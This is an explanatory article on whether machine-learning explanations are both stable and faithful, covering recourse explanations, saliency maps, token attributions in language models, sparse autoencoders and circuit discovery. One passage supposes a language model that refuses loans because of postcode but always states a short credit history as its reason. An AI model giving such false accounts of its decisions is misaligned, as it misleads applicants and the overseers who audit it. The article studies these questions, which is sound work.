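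The applicants are almost identical, but the first should mainly reduce her credit use and the second should mainly lengthen her credit history. Both explanations are correct. Either target would get either applicant approved, and for each applicant, the other's target is only about 2% further away than her own. The instability does little harm because it comes from a near-tie between two good options. It would matter more if the explanation mentioned only one option and that option were impossible for the applicant.

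Under mild conditions, the nearest alternative can jump only at inputs where two or more alternatives are equally near. In the simplest classification setting, these inputs take up no volume, like a line drawn on a page. But Fokkema and colleagues warn against dismissing them, since many people can be close to the line and have neighbours on the other side. They also prove that the nearest alternative changes continuously if the set of acceptable inputs is convex, meaning every point on a straight line between two acceptable inputs is also acceptable. The set in the loan example isn't convex, because the bank would approve values of (1, 0.1) or (0.1, 1) but not their midpoint, (0.55, 0.55).

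Fokkema and colleagues say that when the purpose is recourse, a usable direction should come before stability. This seems right for an individual applicant, who gains nothing from a stable explanation she can't act on. They also suggest giving people all the directions that would work. Both applicants would then receive nearly the same two options, but the explanation would be longer.

### Whether an explanation of an unstable model should be stable

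Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the example of an image classifier to distinguish debugging a model from studying what it models. The classifier relies partly on the main object and partly on background noise, and the influence of the noise varies from image to image. An engineer debugging the classifier should probably see the noisy pixels, because they affected the output. For someone studying what the classifier models, the explanation should keep to the evidence that the classifier uses consistently, and may need to be more stable than the classifier itself.

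The case for favouring fidelity when debugging is stronger than the case for favouring stability when learning about the world. If a tiny change in the input alters which features a model relies on, the model has a fault, and an explanation that hides the fault makes the model look more reliable than it is. Favouring stability to learn about the world also requires assuming that a model's stable behaviour reflects reality. But a classifier may consistently rely on a hospital's label in the corner of its scans, and a stable, faithful explanation would then highlight the label rather than any sign of disease.

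The position paper *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (May 2026) is more optimistic about stability. It argues that without robustness, the same behaviour can have several conflicting interpretations, and that robustness should help researchers find the faithful ones because some findings should hold across different methods. Agreement between independent methods is useful evidence, but methods that share a flaw can produce the same wrong answer.

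SmoothGrad already computes the gradient at many nearby inputs, so software could report how much those gradients vary as well as their average. For the ripple model, the average slope is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 7.1. For the straight line f(x) = x, the average is also 1.0 but the standard deviation is zero. A person interested in the trend could use the average, and an engineer could see from the large spread that the ripple model is uneven. The extra number makes the explanation slightly longer, but users wouldn't have to choose between a stable summary and a faithful one.

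### Steadier models and fidelity

Training a less curved model should in theory reduce the conflict, because it can make gradient explanations more faithful as well as more stable. Yeh and colleagues show that if a model's gradients at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs, the gradient explanation's infidelity has an upper limit proportional to L².

Their 2019 experiment with an adversarially trained digit classifier seems to confirm this. The max-sensitivity of gradient × input fell from 2.32 on an ordinary classifier to 0.21 on the adversarially trained one, and its infidelity fell from 2.42 to 0.36. But infidelity is measured in squared units of the model's output, so it falls whenever the output responds less to perturbations. It fell by a factor of roughly 5 to 9 for every method they tested, including the one designed to minimise it. Much of the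 improvement may therefore come from smaller output changes rather than better explanations. Dividing infidelity by the mean squared change in the output would help separate these effects.

More recent evidence is mixed. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, which found in March 2026 that adversarial training made heat maps more stable under random noise, also tested their fidelity. The test removes the highest-scoring pixels first and measures how fast the model's accuracy falls, with higher scores for a faster fall. These are the results for ordinary training / adversarial training / adversarial training with blurred feature maps:

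| Dataset | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 0.22 / 0.21 / 0.23 | 0.32 / 0.31 / 0.28 |
| Small photographs | 0.20 / 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.49 |
| Larger photographs | 0.13 / 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.33 / 0.40 / 0.38 |

Adversarial training raised fidelity in three of the six comparisons, left it unchanged in one and lowered it slightly in two. Adding the blur improved the gradient's score on all three datasets but never improved the score of integrated gradients. Even the gains are hard to interpret, because each column of figures compares explanations of different models. A model whose accuracy collapses when *any* pixels are missing will get a high score regardless of the explanation. Testing each model on images with random pixels removed would show how much of the score is due to the explanation.

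Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, studied a different kind of robustness, how well a model performs when a misleading shortcut stops working. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added clues correlated with the correct label, such as a coloured square in the corner. They trained a ResNet18 and a vision transformer on these images with several methods that use a mask of the clothing to direct the model towards the right evidence.

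Training on images with the background removed gave the clearest gains when the shortcut was separate from the clothing. Methods that alter the training images, such as this one, raised accuracy when the shortcut was absent by up to 4.8 percentage points on average. Methods that directly constrained the explanations changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points, but raised the share of credit the explanations gave to the clothing by up to 14 points. Neither improvement reliably led to higher fidelity, which Dembinsky and colleagues tested by perturbing the images.

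This result shows that a model can become more robust, or its heat maps can move to the object that people expect, without the maps describing its decisions more accurately. Anyone who retrains a model to get better explanations therefore still has to measure their fidelity on the new model. The result doesn't show what happens when a model becomes more stable under tiny input changes.

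## Explanations of language models

Words are discrete, so text cannot be changed in tiny steps as a pixel's brightness can. Researchers therefore count two texts as similar if they differ only by a synonym, a paraphrase or the order of the same material. Any of these edits can alter the meaning, in which case the explanation should change too, so a study of stability in text also has to show that the meaning stayed the same.

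### Replacing words with synonyms

*Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (Sinha, Chen and colleagues, 2021) presents ExplainFooler, an algorithm that searches for word substitutions that change an explanation but not the predicted label. It ranks the words of a sentence by how much deleting each one changes the prediction. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms and keeps the version whose explanation differs most from the original explanation. A substitute must be the same part of speech as the word it replaces, and automatic similarity scores for the word and the sentence must stay within set limits.

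The table gives the average rank correlation between integrated gradients explanations before and after the changes, for sentences from film reviews. In each pair, the first figure is for substitutions chosen by the search and the second for substitutions chosen at random.

| Share of words replaced | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 0.65 / 0.80 | 0.64 / 0.81 | 0.53 / 0.73 |
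| 20–30% | 0.42 / 0.59 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.30 / 0.42 |
| 40–50% | 0.31 / 0.47 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.14 / 0.36 |

Random substitutions account for more than half of the drop from 1 in every cell, so an explanation can change a lot without any attacker. The adversarially trained model had the least stable explanations.

The evidence that the substitutions preserved the meaning is weak. In one example, "a sometimes tedious film" became "a occasionally exasperating flick", and the model's confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.57. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, roughly doubled. The results for RoBERTa are the most convincing, because its average confidence stayed at 0.98 even after four substitutions. LIME's explanations changed about as much as those from integrated gradients, but some of that change may be sampling noise from LIME.

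### Larger models and longer texts

*Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) added one token to the end of each of ten prompts and compared the sets of most important tokens before and after. The Jaccard index was 0.62 for GPT-3.5, 0.45 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.44 for Claude 2.1, all now old models. If both sets are the same size, an index of 0.45 means they share 62% of their tokens. Ten prompts are too few to rank the models, but the change is large for a single added token.

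*Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) studies conversations in which a language model gives an unsafe answer, and tries to identify the user turns and passages that led to it. It measures accuracy with F1, which combines the share of selected items that are correct with the share of correct items that are selected. After the researchers paraphrased every user turn, F1 fell from 61.9 to 46.9 for turns and from 91.4 to only 88.0 for passages. They kept the original labels, which assumes that paraphrasing didn't change which turns mattered.

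Prompts often state the same fact twice, and credit can then shift between the two statements, as it does between correlated features. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) proposes a method, RISE, that accounts for this redundancy. Its rankings are somewhat less stable under paraphrase than those of other methods, but editing the text it highlights changes the model's behaviour more, so its explanations may be more faithful.

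Changing the model can also change token rankings. *The Attribution Impossibility* compares attention-based rankings across ten variants of one model and reports an average rank correlation of 0.64.

### Which attribution measures still work

| Measure | What changes for text |
|---|---|
| Feature count, entropy | Nothing, once the evaluator has fixed the unit (token, word or passage) |
| Top-k overlap, rank correlation | The evaluator first has to match the words of the two texts |
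| Local Lipschitz estimate, max-sensitivity | The neighbourhood needs a new definition, and so does the distance that the Lipschitz estimate divides by |
| Infidelity, sufficiency, comprehensiveness | Deleting or masking tokens replaces numerical changes, and the remaining text may be ungrammatical |
| Stability rate | Nothing, because it already reveals whole tokens |

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) uses two of these adaptations. The first adds Gaussian noise to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model, and measures how much the scores vary. The older formulas still work with this method, but a noisy embedding usually doesn't correspond to a real word. The second rewrites active sentences as passive ones, matches words between the two versions and computes the rank correlation of their scores. This method uses real sentences,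 but the passive version contains words such as "was" and "by" that may have no counterpart in the original.

Matching also requires a way to score words that split into several tokens. Sinha and colleagues give each such word the token score with the largest absolute value. In deletion tests, Sun and colleagues remove the same number of distinct tokens for every type of explanation. Otherwise, an explanation made of long passages would seem more faithful just because the test deletes more text.

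### Written explanations

A language model can also explain an answer in words. Its stated reasons can vary with random sampling or with the wording of the question, and a test has to separate these two causes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) does this for models' choices. It distinguishes *sampling stability*, which is how much the choices agree across repeated runs of one prompt, from *perturbation stability*, which is how much they agree across versions of the prompt that differ only in irrelevant details. An evaluator could apply the same design to explanations by recording the main reason in each reply and comparing those reasons.

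A formula from *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) could serve for the comparison across wordings. The paper uses it for answers. The evaluator writes k paraphrases, collects one reply to each, and computes

paraphrase consistency = (number of replies that give the most common answer) / k

Suppose a language model is asked why a loan was refused, in five different wordings, and answers "short credit history" three times and "delinquency" twice. Its consistency, the share of replies that give the most common answer, is 0.6. The lowest possible score with five wordings is 0.2, which occurs when every reply is different.

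The paper removes sampling noise by greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This can exaggerate the effect of wording. Suppose that one word determines the reason given, and that the only candidates are "credit" and "delinquency". If "credit" has a probability of 51% under one wording and 49% under another, greedy decoding gives a different reason for each. But two sampled replies would agree about half the time whether or not the wording changed, so the wording hardly matters. Sampling several replies to each paraphrase would show this, but would require more queries.

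A language model's explanation can be stable but unfaithful. For example, a model might refuse loan applicants because of their postcode but always write that their credit history is too short. Paraphrasing or rerunning the prompt does not change the stated reason, so the explanation is perfectly stable. To test its fidelity, an evaluator has to change the application. If a longer credit history leaves the decision the same and a new postcode reverses it, the stated reason is false. This mismatch is possible because the model generates its reasons as text, which need not describe the computation behind the decision. Taking the most common reason from many samples would make the explanation more stable but not more faithful.

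*Beyond Unsafe Detection* provides a related measurement of fidelity. On 250 conversations, it compared three ways of identifying the turns responsible for a failure:

| Source of the attribution | F1 for turns | Share of selected turns that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's own method | 63.6 | 56% |
| A separate model acting as a safety judge | 39.5 | 31% |
| The model that gave the answer | 35.6 | 26% |

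The model explained its own failures no better than an outside judge did, so the test gave no evidence that it had privileged knowledge of them. However, the test required the model to point to turns, and its accuracy might be higher or lower if it gave reasons in free text.

### Sparse autoencoders

Other explanations describe what happens inside a model. At each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations, and a single number often responds to several unrelated things. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. For activations h, it computes

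z = σ(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The first line gives the strength of each feature, and σ sets most of the strengths to zero. The second line rebuilds the activations by adding the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength. Training reduces the squared difference between h and ĥ. People or other models then label each feature based on the text that activates it. One such label is "adverbs that express frequency".

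For SAEs, the number of active features measures complexity, and the reconstruction error measures fidelity to the activations. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report both for SAEs with 16,384 features, trained on one layer of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. They also retrain the SAEs with different random seeds and call a feature stable if a similar one appears in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appears in at most 5%.

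| Type of SAE | Active features per token | Variation in activations explained | Unstable features | Stable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 88.2% | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |
| ReLU with a sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |

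TopK sparse autoencoders keep a fixed number of the strongest features, while JumpReLU sparse autoencoders learn a threshold for each feature. With TopK, using fewer active features makes the dictionary more stable but the reconstruction less accurate. JumpReLU with 93 active features explains as much variation as TopK with 80, but has about a third as many unstable features.

Even the simplest of these explanations is long for a human reader. With 32 active features per token, a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 feature activations in a single layer.

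Reconstruction error also treats all variation in the activations as equally important, whether or not it affects the output. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, therefore includes a measure that puts the reconstruction back into the model:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H − H₀)

Here H is the model's error in predicting the next token with its original activations, H* is the error with the reconstruction, and H₀ is the error with the activations set to zero. If these are 3.0, 3.1 and 10.0, the SAE recovers 98.6% of the loss. Zeroing a layer raises the error so much that even a mediocre reconstruction can get a high score, so the raw increase in error, here 0.1, is worth reporting too.

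*SAEBench* calls a good balance of sparsity and fidelity "necessary but not sufficient". *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows why with a toy model whose true features are known. When an SAE has fewer active features than the toy model uses, it can reconstruct the activations better with false features than with the true ones. Suppose the true features are the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the SAE may use only one feature to reconstruct the activation (1, 1). Either true feature leaves a squared error of 1, while a false feature halfway between them leaves no error.

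### Whether retraining finds the same features

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on identical data, changing only the random seed. They matched each feature in one SAE with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairs that maximised average similarity. They did this once using the encoder directions, which detect features, and once using the decoder directions, which rebuild the activations. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

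By this test, the two SAEs shared 42% of their features on Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the SAEs were larger. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features had clear labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest match in another SAE responded to fragments of words. A clear label is therefore poor evidence that another training run would produce the same feature.

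Gerasimov and colleagues partly explain why some features are unstable. These features lie in a region of the activations that every run finds, but each run divides that region differently, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. In a synthetic test, features confined to a shared plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs, while the other features nearly always reappeared.

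Unstable features also have less effect on the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, to allow for how rarely the unstable ones are active, and predictions still worsened much less. Training for longer didn't eliminate unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8%. Building a new SAE from the features that recurred most often across several runs did help. After brief retraining, the new SAE explained nearly as much variation as an ordinary one.

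Another of their experiments shows why stability is worth checking. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, can still get high scores for their automatically generated labels, but few of their features reappear when the seed changes.

SAEs with similar reconstruction quality can also learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, a TopK-style SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed nearly as well as the reference but shared only 2% of its features, by the same strict test. One trained on 50 million tokens shared 29%.

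### Features under small changes to the text

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) had a language model replace one word of a prompt with a synonym, in 50 different ways. They compared the features active at the end of the prompt before and after the replacement. Between 66% and 73% of the most active features stayed the same, depending on the model and sparse autoencoder. The most damaging single token they found in a search reduced the overlap to about 20–30%.

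However, none of the individually tracked features switched on or off after a synonym replacement. These were the strongest and weakest features for each prompt, so the changes probably happened among features near the cut-off, where short lists of attributions are also unstable. Some change is correct, because many features respond to spelling or punctuation and a synonym is spelled differently.

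In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) test whether a noun's features stay active when adjectives are added to it. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features active for "shovel" should remain active for "yellow shovel". They built 200 such sequences with up to five adjectives each and counted how many of the noun's original features disappeared. They report a substantial mismatch between the changes in active features and people's judgement of how much the concept had changed. TopK SAEs can't pass this test because every new active feature has to displace an old one.

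### Circuits

To find a circuit, the part of a network responsible for a task, researchers compare pairs of prompts. For verb agreement, these might be "The book on the table" and "The books on the table". They score each connection in the network by how much it contributes to the difference in output, average the scores over many pairs and keep the highest-scoring connections. The usual measure of fidelity is

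faithfulness = (difference in output with only the circuit active) / (difference in output for the full model)

A perfect circuit scores 1. The ratio can be misleading when the full model's difference is close to zero. If the difference is 0.10 for the circuit and 0.02 for the model, faithfulness is 5, although the two differences are only 0.08 apart. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) attributes many extreme scores for individual prompts to this formula rather than to bad circuits.

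Different samples of prompts can produce different circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the circuit search on 100 resampled datasets for tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, and found highly unstable circuits. This is partly because a connection's importance varies from prompt to prompt. Even the exact scores they computed for one task varied widely between prompts of the same kind. Faster approximations added further noise, and selecting only the top connections amplified it.

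Better scoring can reduce this noise. Wu and colleagues' method measures how each connection's signal changes along the path between the two prompts, instead of assuming a constant rate. With this method, circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with the standard method and were about equally faithful.

A language model can handle rephrased versions of the same task differently. In GPT-2 small, the sentence templates for verb agreement fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Suppose each group relies on 200 connections, with none in common. A circuit for both groups then needs 400 connections, while one with 200 has to leave out at least half of what the model uses. Wu and colleagues doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that people can phrase in countless ways. They also found no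 strong evidence that training the model to use fewer connections solves the problem.

An unstable circuit may still be useful for changing a model's behaviour. *CircuitSteer* (2026) builds circuits from SAE features in Gemma-2-2B and combines those features into a direction, which it adds to the activations to reduce unwanted behaviour. When it built circuits for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from two different samples of examples, their connections had a Jaccard index of only 0.58, but the resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97. The direction is an average over many features, so it hardly depends on exactly which connections the search selects. Either circuit could therefore be used to reduce sycophancy, but the two identify different sets of connections as its cause.
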